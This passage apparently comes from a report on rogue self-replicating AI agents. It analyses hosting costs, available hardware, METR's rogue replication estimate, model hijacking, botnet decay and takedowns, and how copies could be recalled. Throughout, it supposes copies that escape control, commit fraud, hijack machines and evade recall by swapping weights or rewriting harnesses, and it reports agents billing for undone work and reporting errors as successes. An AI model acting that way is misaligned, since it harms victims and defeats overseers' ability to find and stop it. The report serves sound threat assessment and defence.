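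Speed depends mostly on how fast the machine reads its memory, because a model like Llama must read all its weights for each token it produces. The RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, reads about 936 gigabytes a second, which limits Llama 3.1 8B to about 58 tokens a second in a single conversation. At that speed an agent could write 10,000 tokens in three minutes, compared with seven hours on the television boxes in Anthropic's experiment. One reading of the weights can also serve several conversations, so a single loaded model can run many agents at little extra cost.

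Large models use a lot of power. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100, nearly as much as an average American home uses. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, enough to hold K3, draws around 14 kilowatts and needs industrial cooling. A copy on a gaming card adds only a few hundred watts, and the owner might notice the fan noise before the increase in the electricity bill.

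An agent sends and receives mostly text, so a copy needs little network capacity except when sending its weights to a new host. But when a model is split across several machines, they have to exchange intermediate results for every token, which is one reason a model runs so slowly when split across cheap devices.

### What a copy costs per day

Rental prices are a fair measure of what a host is worth, even to a copy that steals it. *GPU rental prices*, from overfeed.news, collects them daily from RunPod and Vast.ai, two marketplaces for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The table's lower figures use the cheapest listings on 14 November 2026. Its upper figures use overfeed.news' typical price for the RTX 3090 and, for the other chips, the late-November prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

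| Model | Memory for the weights | Rented hardware | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | One RTX 3090 | $2 to $5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | One H100 | $48 to $71 |
| Kimi K3, compressed | About 540 GB | Five H200s | $240 to $830 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,560 GB | Eight B300s | $1,330 to $2,080 |

At the upper prices, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B costs about $1,700 a year to host, and a copy of K3 about $760,000. Developers do not publish the sizes of the leading private models, so a copy of one may cost more or less than a copy of K3.

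These prices are for someone renting a few chips. On the day of the count, overfeed.news showed 30 offers for the RTX 3090 on Vast.ai and 13 for the H200. The cheapest listing for another gaming card, the GTX 1660, had risen in a week from about 5 cents an hour to 68 cents. A few thousand copies looking for hosts at the same time would probably empty such a market, or at least push up prices. Larger cloud companies have far more chips, but they tend to know more about their customers.

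A copy that pays its own rent also has to earn enough to start others. Suppose it earns e dollars a day, pays c dollars a day in rent and needs s dollars to start another copy. It can pay for at most (e − c)/s new copies a day, so copies have to last more than s/(e − c) days on average for the population to grow. If a small copy earns $10 a day, pays $5 and needs $50 to start another, it has to last more than ten days. If its earnings fall to $6, it has to last more than 50. Earnings would tend to fall as the population grew, because the copies would compete for the same work or fraud victims.

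### Where the hosts are

Most of the computing power for AI is in large data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were operating. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These chips can run any current model at full speed. Five companies could therefore search or switch off most of the hosts suitable for a frontier-sized copy, although many of the chips run customers' programs, which the owners do not routinely inspect.

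The other 29%, nearly six million H100-equivalents, belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, AI developers and customers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels "Other", who hold a significant minority of the world's total. A small cluster in this group could run K3, perhaps in compressed form, or several copies of a medium-sized model. Epoch excludes chips smuggled into China from its Chinese figures, so investigators trying to find every possible host would start with an incomplete list.

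Consumer graphics cards are much more numerous and much harder to list. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics market, counted 12.5 million sold in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about 50 million a year. Since people keep a card for several years, well over 100 million are probably in use. Many have too little memory for a 27-billion-parameter model, but most recent ones can hold a compressed 8-billion-parameter model.

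Household devices, such as phones, routers and television boxes, are even more numerous, but few can run a useful agent alone. A million hijacked television boxes, grouped in fifteens as in Anthropic's experiment, would together produce about 26,000 tokens a second, which a handful of data-centre servers could match. The devices would be useful to a copy because they are hard to find, rather than for the work they could do.

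Copies become less capable as they move to cheaper hosts, though the loss is shrinking. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often than the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has over four times as many parameters. A gaming card bought in 2020 can run better models today than when it was new, so improvements in small models increase the number of useful hosts even without new chips.

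### METR's estimate

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early analysis of these limits, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It considered whether AI agents outside anyone's control could earn money, buy computing power with it and grow into a large population. One possible source of income was business email fraud, in which criminals impersonate managers or suppliers to redirect payments. METR estimated that agents capturing a small share of this market could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

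METR found no decisive barrier to such growth, but its staff disagreed about whether the agents were likely to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. At late-November prices, renting 10,000 H100s would cost about $708,000 a day, or $258 million a year. The fraud income would roughly cover this if the agents took business from experienced criminals, moved the money without losing much of it and found companies willing to rent them the hardware. METR's finding doesn't show that agents could do all of this at once, because several moderate obstacles can together stop a population of agents even if none would stop it alone.

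METR decided to give this threat a lower priority than others, and the limited computing power involved is a reason to agree. The five leading AI developers each used between about 615,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Even if a rogue population reached 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would have less than 2% of the computing power of the smallest of these developers. It could hold about 10,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, or 500 of K3, and each copy could run many agents. That would be enough to commit a great deal of fraud, but the agents would struggle to keep up with the companies in developing better AI.

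Ten thousand H100-equivalents were about 2.6% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024 and about 0.6% a year later, so the comparison has become less favourable to a rogue population since METR's analysis. But agents have become much more capable, and the weights of strong models are now public. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that models reached external computer systems during evaluations involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anyone repeating METR's analysis today would have less reason to doubt that agents could operate alone, but their ability to find 10,000 processors would be about as doubtful as before.

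METR has since studied agents that already have access to large amounts of computing power. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents would run on an AI company's own processors without permission. Such an agent would not have to find a host or earn money to pay for one, but the company could switch off the machines.

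### Identity checks

Cloud companies often ask new customers for identity documents, a phone number or a payment card before renting them powerful processors. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models could not reliably complete these checks. They also reproduce results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highly on tasks related to obtaining compute. The two findings are compatible because operating a cloud account and persuading a company to open one are different skills. Grey and Segerie likewise wrote in 2025 that models could already start cloud servers but failed identity checks. They expected models to overcome this and the other remaining barriers, perhaps within a few generations.

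Both models in those results are now old. The self-copying experiments of 2026 do not test whether newer models would do better, since none of the systems had to open an account. The experiments do suggest that identity checks matter less than they seemed to in 2025, because a system that can break into machines doesn't need to rent them. The checks remain a serious obstacle for frontier-sized copies, since servers that can run K3 are rarer than the test machines and their owners usually guard them better.

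Cryptocurrency could make it easier for a copy to pay for hosting. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people can open accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification, and that the payments are irreversible. An agent could use this to hold money without a bank, but it would still need a hosting provider that accepted such payments without checking who the customer was. The paper lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the possible dangers of combining crypto and AI, and says that researchers still have to work out which of these dangers are realistic.

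Thieves can also avoid the checks by using someone else's account. METR lost AI credits worth about $600,000 when attackers stole one of its keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a paid service), according to the security company GajShield, which blames poor access control on an experimental dashboard. That sum would rent enough hardware to run a copy of K3 for more than nine months. A stolen key would not last that long if the victim checked its bills, since the key's owner or the provider can cancel it within minutes of noticing the theft. Governments could require stricter checks on new customers, but these would do little about stolen accounts and nothing about hijacked machines.

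### Hijacked models

Criminals already take computing power from other people's AI systems, a practice that security researchers call LLMjacking, after "large language model". They look for servers whose owners have left a model open to the internet, or steal keys to commercial models, and send their own requests. The victim pays for the processors or the tokens. If the provider of a commercial model bans the account for abuse, the victim loses access and the criminal switches to another victim.

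In October 2026, the security company Symantec described a malicious agent built to work this way. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that Symantec used a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service to capture the agent's full instructions that summer. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and came with about 74 tools, including ones for finding targets, stealing passwords and managing networks of hijacked computers. The agent was also supposed to install programs that generate cryptocurrency and to reinfect machines that people had cleaned.

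The case shows that people are trying to build agents that run on stolen computing power, but it is limited evidence that such agents succeed. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec captured a plan rather than a completed attack. Symantec's researchers said that none of the techniques were new, but that combining them in one agent that an operator could simply give a goal was. Nothing in Poireault's account suggests that the agent copied a model's weights. The agent relied on other people's models for its reasoning, so it could not work if it ran out of exposed models and stolen keys.

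Such an agent would have many competitors. Techzine describes an earlier campaign, Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which one group searched for exposed AI services and others checked the access and sold it. Researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against their decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy that received more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 23% of the traffic came from searches for AI systems to exploit, and the last week included 175 active attempts to hijack the model.

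An easily hijacked server is likely to have several criminals using it already. They would slow one another down, and an owner whose model had become slow or expensive would have a reason to investigate. A self-copying system might remove its rivals and fix the flaw it had used to get in, as some conventional malware does. But it would then have to keep defending the server, and if it shared the server instead, it would get less work done there.

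A copy on stolen hosting pays no rent (c = 0), so it does not need an income to survive, and authorities cannot shut it down by freezing its money. Starting another copy mainly takes the time needed to find and take over a machine. Unlike the owners of rented machines, the owners of hijacked ones never agreed to host a copy and will usually stop it once they find out.

### Does a limit make recall possible?

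The limited number of possible hosts makes copies of frontier-sized models much easier to recall. If a copy of K3 needs the equivalent of 20 H100s, all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could have held about 800,000 copies, even if they had run nothing else. This estimate is rough because H100-equivalents measure processing speed rather than memory. In practice, copies could use only the capacity they could rent or steal. Searching a few hundred thousand possible hosts would be expensive, but they are large, use a lot of power and mostly have professional operators.

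The limit does not remove the copies by itself. Even if the five largest owners cleared every copy from their data centres and kept them out, the remaining 29% of computing power could still hold about 230,000 copies of K3, many of them in countries that might not cooperate. To recall the rest, investigators would also have to get most of the smaller owners to check their machines, or cut off the income of copies that paid rent.

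A limit of 100 million graphics cards is too high to constrain small models. A population could occupy one card in 10,000 and still have 10,000 copies, spread among owners who have never looked for one. Since the copies would never run short of hosts, recalling them would depend on finding them or making them fail.

A frontier-sized population that was losing its hosts might also retreat to cheaper ones. Its agents could switch to a small model, store K3's weights on an ordinary disk and load them again when a suitable server became available. They would be less capable in the meantime, which could help defenders a great deal if the worst harms require a frontier model. But they would also be scattered among private homes instead of in data centres, where people could search for them. Defenders would gain most by guarding the large servers before the agents had a small model good enough to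 keep them going.

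## How unmaintained copies decay

Restarts, replaced hardware, security updates and changed passwords remove running copies even if nobody looks for them. Changes to the software they rely on can also stop them, and defenders may adopt better models while the copies stay the same. A restart can end a copy within hours, while the other changes usually take months or years.

### Losing the host

The best measurements come from household devices, which criminals have hijacked in large numbers since 2016. That year a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of routers, cameras and similar devices, though restarting a device removed it. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked two of Mirai's descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for eight months from July 2022. The median infection lasted 5.55 hours for Hajime and 7.32 hours for Mozi. These figures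 mostly measure the time until the next restart, because an infected device took on a new identity after each one. The botnet often recaptured the same device soon afterwards.

The two populations hardly shrank, even though nobody had updated Hajime since 2018 and Mozi's operators had been under arrest since June 2021. Hajime lost an average of 11.5 infections a day out of about 22,000, and Mozi lost 1.3 out of about 26,000. This is strong evidence that a population of neglected copies can last for years, even if most of its members last less than a day.

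By contrast, Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 300 million attempted break-ins on 7,500 decoy devices to find that Mirai and its early variants would die out if their operators stopped pushing new infections. Consistent with this, between 58% and 74% of Mirai infections in a trial with internet customers went away without anyone notifying the owner, and only 5% of the customers who got rid of an infection were reinfected in the next five months.

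Both findings may be right. Mirai got in by guessing common passwords, while Hajime has ten ways into devices and Mozi has fifteen, so the latter two had more machines to spread to. In the growth model's terms, Mirai's R without its operators was below 1, and its descendants' R was close to 1. A fairly small difference in design can therefore determine whether an unmaintained population disappears.

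Restarts would be a bigger problem for AI copies than for these programs, which are tiny. A copy held only in memory would have to receive gigabytes of weights again after every restart. It could avoid this by saving the weights to disk and starting automatically, but the owner might then find them, and many household devices have no room for them.

Hosts that operators choose and look after last longer. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, tracked a botnet called Raptor Train. Hijacked devices stayed in the botnet for an average of 17 days, which means a loss rate m of about 0.06 a day. The servers that controlled them, most of which were rented, stayed for an average of about 77 days.

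### Losing access

A security update keeps a program out of the machines that install it, but many machines never get the update. Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers. All the updates needed to stop it were available by early 2009, but infections kept rising until about the end of 2010. After that they fell by 37% a year in the median country, and by only 23% in slower ones. According to *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the addresses the worm contacted for instructions, even though its creators had abandoned it. Softpedia quoted the researchers as saying that cleanup seemed "even slower than the replacement of machines running Windows XP".

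Someone new can also take control of abandoned copies. SecurityWeek reports that after the operators of a version of the PlugX worm, which spreads on USB drives, lost control of it, it was still sending requests from 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses each day. The security firm Sekoia, which was collecting these requests, warned that anyone who took over the server receiving them could send commands to the infected machines.

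Stolen keys and accounts usually stop working sooner than exploits of unpatched flaws, because the owner notices the charges. This matters most for agents that don't carry their own model weights and depend on an account with a model provider.

### Software that stops working

Programs depend on components that other people change or withdraw. Shabani, Alian and colleagues (2024), in *Dockerfile Flakiness*, measured how often this breaks software that nobody has touched. They studied Dockerfiles, which are recipes for installing a program and everything it needs on a fresh machine. Between April and December 2023, they repeatedly rebuilt 8,132 projects whose recipes had worked at the start. Of these, 798 (9.8%) failed at least once for reasons outside the project, most often because of a component the recipe installs.

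If every failure had been permanent, half the recipes would still have worked after about five years. But these recipes were unusually durable, since more than half of the 18,055 projects the researchers first tried did not build at all. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) reports an attempt to rerun the code behind published research, in which the required components failed to install for 34% of 15,817 notebooks.

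These failures happen when somebody installs a program, so their main effect would be to stop an AI system from setting up new copies. A copy that is already running has its components and can usually keep running. In the growth model, software decay therefore lowers b more than it raises m. A system could avoid most of this decay by packing all its components together with the weights, which would make the transfer somewhat larger.

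An AI system may also be able to fix the problem. A repair tool that Shabani and colleagues built around a language model fixed 74% of the broken recipes, while an older tool without one fixed less than 6%. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

Shared files disappear too, though slowly. Shabani and colleagues started from a list of 20,526 fairly popular GitHub projects created by June 2020. By 2023, 12% had been deleted, had become private or no longer contained the recipe. That is a loss of about 4% a year at the files' original addresses, not counting copies that other people had kept.

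### Falling behind

A copy that never changes also faces better opponents each year. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. If defenders' models kept improving at that pace, a copy at large for two years would face systems that could complete tasks nine times as long as it could. It would also earn less, because customers could hire something better for the same price.

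How much this shortens a copy's life depends on where it runs. A cloud company can use the newest models to search its own servers, but nobody does that for an old television box. Hajime kept infecting new devices through attacks that had been public for years, because the devices were just as out of date. Newer rivals don't necessarily displace old programs either. Early Mirai variants competed for the same devices, but Böck and colleagues found only 611 cases in eight months in which Hajime or Mozi might have taken a device from the other.

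The table converts these measurements into half-lives, assuming a constant rate of loss. The first two rows count every loss, and the next two subtract new infections from the losses.

| What was lost | Source | Approximate half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked devices in Raptor Train | Black Lotus Labs | 12 days |
| Control servers in Raptor Train | Black Lotus Labs | 53 days |
| Conficker's population in the median country | *Post-mortem of a Zombie* | 18 months |
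| Hajime's population | Böck and colleagues | 3.7 years |
| Working installation recipes | Shabani and colleagues | 5 years or more |

### Copies that somebody maintains

Stored weights do not wear out as long as someone keeps copying them, and a person who wants to run an old model can repair the software around it.

Running copies can also outlast decay if someone profits from them. The Raptor Train botnet had about 30,000 devices in August 2024, more than four years after it began. Devices stayed in it for 17 days on average, so its operators had to capture or recapture about 1,800 a day to maintain that size. Most of their malicious programs could not survive a restart, and Black Lotus Labs thinks the operators did not mind because so many other devices were vulnerable. They did much of the upkeep by hand, logging in to their servers during Chinese working hours from Monday to Friday.

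Decay therefore reliably removes copies that can neither spread nor repair themselves. If a population still spreads but nobody maintains it, decay takes years to remove it, if it ever does. Decay barely affects populations that operators maintain. An AI agent might be able to do this maintenance itself by finding new hosts, repairing its software and replacing its weights with newer ones from a public hub.

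### When an agent replaces its own weights

An agent built on Qwen3.6-27B could download a better open-weight model, pass its notes and accounts on to it, and delete the old file. A government that had ordered the recall of every agent running Qwen3.6-27B could then declare the recall a success even though the agent was still operating.

Identifying the agent by its harness and notes would work better, but the agent can rewrite those as well. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents designed to write their own accounts of who they are and how they should act, in text files that do not depend on a particular model.

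Descent is probably the most useful test of which agents a recall should cover. Investigators would treat an agent as a target if an earlier target had set it up, whatever model it now used, and they could trace its descent through network and account records. After enough changes, though, two branches might share only their origin, and one of them might be harmless. Authorities could instead target any agent that runs on a machine without the owner's permission. They would not have to decide which agents were the same, but they could never declare the recall finished, because unrelated agents would keep appearing.

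Switching to another model's weights is also risky for the agent. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to copy itself in most runs. An agent that switched to a model like that could end its own line of copies, unless it tested the model first or found a version trained not to refuse.

### Can agents keep themselves running for months?

By December 2026, researchers and hobbyists had run agents for a few days to several months. The tests with the least human help were short, and the agents did badly at earning money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and used about $2,800 of computing, or roughly $130 a day each. One model sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then billed strangers for work it had not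 done.

Newer models did no better in a test by Andon Labs that began on 30 November. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, so the result is weak evidence about agents willing to commit fraud. Three days is also very little time to build a business.

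Nearly all of Bottleneck Labs' agents chose to sleep for most of the test, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. Sleeping this much is bad for a business, but it might suit a copy on a stolen host, which would use little power and attract little attention while asleep. A copy on a rented server would have to keep paying rent while it slept.

Over longer periods, agents tend to drift from their task. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests them on weeks of replayed events. In one run, an agent using Claude Haiku produced daily summaries for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing ones on the last day. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent can become less reliable even if its weights never change. The agent keeps compressing its history and searching a growing store of notes, and either step can introduce mistakes.

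Agents recover better from failures they can see than from hidden ones. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, though weaker agents could be very inefficient, and one repeated a forbidden building command 468 times. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an eight-week study of a working agent system in which the model sometimes reported an error as a plausible success. A copy that wrongly believed it had backed up its weights would discover the mistake only when it needed the backup.

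People helped in all of the longest runs. Masumori and colleagues kept six agents going for about twelve weeks, each with a fixed monthly budget and the goal of keeping itself running. At first the agents woke every five minutes and spent most of their daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. The agents earned some outside income, but people created their accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes Claude agents that wake five times a day to fix broken builds and update components in eight software projects. This kind of work prevents software decay, but Holloran reviews and approves every change.

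*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a September 2026 review, concludes that the evidence that agents can complete limited tasks is much better than the evidence that they can meet obligations over weeks or months. Even small failure rates compound over time. If a copy met one serious fault a month and repaired each with the 74% success rate of Shabani and colleagues' tool, it would have a 16% chance of lasting six months. With a 99% success rate, the chance would be 94%.

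A population of agents could survive even if no single agent could look after itself for months, as long as agents set up replacements before they failed. Hajime did this without any intelligence.

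## How copies are found and taken down

AI copies that replace their own losses will not die out on their own, so people would have to find and remove them. Nobody has yet had to do this. The closest evidence comes from botnets, which police forces and security companies have been taking down since the late 2000s. A takedown usually has five steps: someone notices a suspicious signal, investigators link it to a network, a court or police force authorises action, many organisations act at once, and someone checks what survived.

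### Noticing a signal

Botnets are often found through the crimes people commit with them. Zorz (2026), in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*, describes a network that ran mainly on cheap Android TV boxes until the security company HUMAN disrupted it in November. The boxes defrauded advertisers by playing adverts in a window the owner never saw. At its peak, the network offered about 40 billion advertising slots a day, more than 4% of all the internet-television traffic HUMAN observed. The traffic was also unusually concentrated in a few cheap device models and one family of apps. Antivirus programs recognised almost none of the newer components, so owners were unlikely to notice the infection themselves.

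Several companies might notice AI copies, but each would have only part of the evidence. A cloud provider could see heavy processor use on an account that normally uses little, and an internet provider could see a household sending gigabytes of data. A model hub could see who downloads a file, but not what they do with it.

People may notice a network and not act against it for years. Researchers first observed Sality, a program that infects other programs on a computer, in 2003, but defenders did not disrupt its network until 31 August 2026. According to *Peer Pressure* (2026), an account of the takedown by the security company CrowdStrike, Sality's operator had spent the previous eight years mainly stealing cryptocurrency, worth at least $150,000.

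### Linking the signal to a network

To find other hijacked machines from one suspicious machine, investigators need something that hijacked machines share and ordinary machines lack. For example, CrowdStrike can recognise the Sality malware in a computer's memory by the cryptographic keys built into the program. The weights of an open model would be a poor way to identify hijacked machines, because every lawful user has the same file. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, would work better until an agent rewrote it. Transfer records might be more useful than either the weights or the harness.

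Criminals sometimes accidentally help investigators identify other criminals. In January 2026, the FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind BADBOX 2.0, an earlier botnet of TV boxes. The operators of another botnet, Kimwolf, then shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into the BADBOX 2.0 control panel, and Krebs on Security (2026) used it to work out who might be running BADBOX 2.0. If nobody directed the AI copies, there would be no operators to identify or arrest.

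### Getting legal authority

A company can usually act on its own machines without going to court. A cloud provider can close an account that breaks its terms, and a model hub can delete a file. Internet providers and domain registries, which manage addresses with endings such as .com, often want a court order before they block somebody. Google obtained one against the BADBOX 2.0 network. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the court compelled internet providers and domain registries to help dismantle it, for instance by blocking traffic to certain addresses.

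Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced the lawsuit on 17 July, more than four months after HUMAN published its findings on BADBOX 2.0 on 5 March. A population of copies that doubled every three days would have filled every host it could reach well before then. Courts can move faster in an emergency, and Google and its partners had already begun disrupting the network before the lawsuit. But a court order may have no force over a foreign host, and police may need separate powers to delete a program from a private computer.

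### Acting at once

If defenders remove a network in stages, its operator can repair it between stages. GameOver Zeus, a botnet disrupted in 2014, could receive instructions through other infected computers or through a changing series of internet addresses. According to CrowdStrike, defenders took over the addresses while sending the infected computers a false list of other members. They had to disrupt the operator's own servers at the same moment, or the operator might have regained control within hours.

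Conficker required much wider cooperation. Its early versions tried 250 new internet addresses a day, any of which its creators could register and use to send instructions. In February 2009 Microsoft and other organisations formed a working group to register the addresses first. The creators responded with a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, with more than 100 endings between them, so the group had to persuade registries around the world to help.

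The Sality operation needed fewer partners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American agencies seized addresses in the United States, while police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe. CrowdStrike disrupted the connections between infected machines on the same day.

A model hub that acted alone would probably achieve little. BADBOX 3.0's operators kept its components on a public code-sharing site, with backups on a second site and on their own server, and some also had another mirror. The operators also ran a relay that let the boxes reach the first site even if a network blocked it. The components averaged only about 1.3 megabytes per download on one mirror. Even a 2-gigabyte model is about 1,500 times larger, so secret mirrors would cost more to run. But an agent that used a popular open model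 could rely on existing public copies.

### Checking what survived

Defenders can often count the machines left in a botnet by setting up a sinkhole, a server that takes the place of the criminals' own. Infected machines keep trying to contact their operator and reach the sinkhole instead. After the Sality operation, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, began passing sinkhole data to internet providers so that the providers could find the machines' owners and help them remove the program. Defenders could not use a sinkhole to count AI copies that reported to nobody.

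Without a good count, defenders can badly overestimate their success. In March 2025, HUMAN Security's *BADBOX 2.0* (2025) put the network of that name at over a million devices. According to Red Hot Cyber, defenders had by then cut off 500,000 of them from their command servers, or nearly half by that count. But Google claimed in a lawsuit that the network had infected more than 10 million devices as of April. The network is very unlikely to have grown tenfold in a month, so the first figure was probably far too low, and defenders may have cut off only about 5%.

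Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Defenders could do something similar with two independent searches. If the first found n₁ copies, the second n₂, and both found the same k, the estimated total would be:

N = n₁ × n₂ / k

If one search found 400 copies, another found 300, and 240 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 500. The two searches together would have found 460 of these, leaving 40 still missing. This estimate assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. If some copies hid well enough to escape both searches, the estimate would undercount them, and those are the copies that matter most.

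### How often botnets come back

Emotet, which criminals used to deliver other malicious programs, infected more than 1.6 million computers in the ten months before its takedown. Police in eight countries worked on the case for nearly two years. In January 2021 they took over its servers, and that April they used an update to remove the program from the computers still connected. By November criminals had rebuilt Emotet using machines that another program, TrickBot, had already infected.

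| Botnet | Peak size | Method | Time taken | What remained | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Several million computers | Registering its addresses in advance | About three months before organised action began | Nearly a million infected machines six years later | Its creators abandoned it |
| Emotet | More than 1.6 million computers over ten months | Seizing servers and removing the program | Nearly two years | The criminals' contacts and other infected machines | November 2021, within ten months |
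| BADBOX 2.0 | More than 10 million devices | Sinkholes, blocking apps and a lawsuit | Four months from disclosure to lawsuit | Operators still at large in January 2026 | Parts reused in BADBOX 3.0 in 2026 |
| Sality | Up to a million machines | False membership lists and address seizures | 23 years after its first appearance | More than 15,000 isolated but infected machines | None reported by early September 2026 |

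The figure for Sality's peak size comes from Europol, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The network was far smaller when it was taken down, so the takedown does not show that the same method would have worked on a million machines.

The BADBOX botnet shows how a population of infected devices can survive repeated takedowns, even if each one succeeds. HUMAN had observed about 74,000 devices in the first version. Germany's cybersecurity agency set up a sinkhole for important servers in December 2024, according to CyberInsider, but version 2.0 was much larger. SecurityWeek reports that 2.0 could not be completely disrupted because some boxes were already compromised somewhere in the supply chain. Each sale could therefore add a new host, however many old ones defenders disconnected. HUMAN has since linked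 BADBOX 3.0 to a particular manufacturer whose devices come with a powerful program preinstalled.

Several other networks have run on television boxes. Krebs on Security reports that Popa used millions of them for four years to relay internet traffic, and that researchers linked it to NetNut, a service run by a publicly traded company. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, reports that the FBI and Google took down NetNut's network in July 2026. In November, Google announced in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that it and its partners had dismantled a network run by Videostrong, the company that made the devices. That network included 1.3 million boxes, according to Arntz (2026) in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*. Dismantling these networks did not make the boxes secure, so self-copying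 AI systems could look for hosts among the same devices.

Defenders can carry out large takedowns fairly often. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four botnets in March 2026 that had together compromised more than three million devices. But malware operators also recover quickly. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an international action in June against StealC, a program that steals passwords. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that StealC was among the targets again in November.

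The two actions against StealC were 20 weeks apart. If defenders removed 99% of a population of AI copies every 20 weeks and did nothing in between, the population would still grow over time unless it took at least three weeks to double. A population that doubled every three days would recover long before the next operation. Large, occasional police actions therefore suit networks that people rebuild slowly. If copies spread quickly, providers would have to keep removing them between police actions.

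Human operators are often the reason a botnet returns. Police in seven countries acted against the Qakbot botnet in 2023, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that it had infected more than 700,000 computers. The operation deleted the program from victims' machines. An FBI official quoted by the department said that Qakbot's alleged leader still went on supplying criminal gangs by other methods. If AI copies had no operator, nobody would have that motive to release them again, but defenders would first have to remove every copy, which botnet takedowns rarely require.

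### Copies that need no commands

An ordinary botnet depends on instructions from its operator. If the infected machines cannot receive new instructions, the operator cannot use them for new crimes. Defenders can therefore stop much of the harm by blocking those instructions, without finding or cleaning most of the machines, which may number in the millions.

Sality was harder to stop because it had no central server to seize. Its machines passed instructions directly to one another, as Martin (2026) explains in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Each machine kept a list of others it could reach and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. CrowdStrike used these checks to replace the infected machines on the lists with its own. Most infected computers were behind firewalls, where CrowdStrike could not contact them directly, so it emptied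 their lists when they next contacted one of its machines.

The method worked because of two weaknesses in Sality. Any computer that answered correctly could join the network, and the operator could not update how its machines communicated. AI agents could avoid both weaknesses by checking one another's identities cryptographically and rewriting their harnesses when defenders found a flaw. Backup channels also make isolation harder, though not impossible. *Disrupting Glassworm* describes how CrowdStrike disrupted a botnet that had four separate ways of receiving instructions, one of them through a public blockchain that nobody could take offline.

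A more basic difficulty is that an AI copy with its own weights doesn't need instructions to continue. It can choose its next target, earn money and set up another copy without contacting anyone. Even after the Sality operation, CrowdStrike warns, malicious programs already installed on the isolated machines keep working until somebody removes them, and one of these could redirect cryptocurrency payments by itself. An isolated AI copy would also keep working, and it could make new plans.

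Isolating copies from one another would still help somewhat. They could not share notes about defenders or divide difficult work, and a population that needed cooperation to grow might start to shrink. A provider could also cut off copies that relied on its commercial model, but defenders would have to disconnect the rest host by host or remove something they all needed.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

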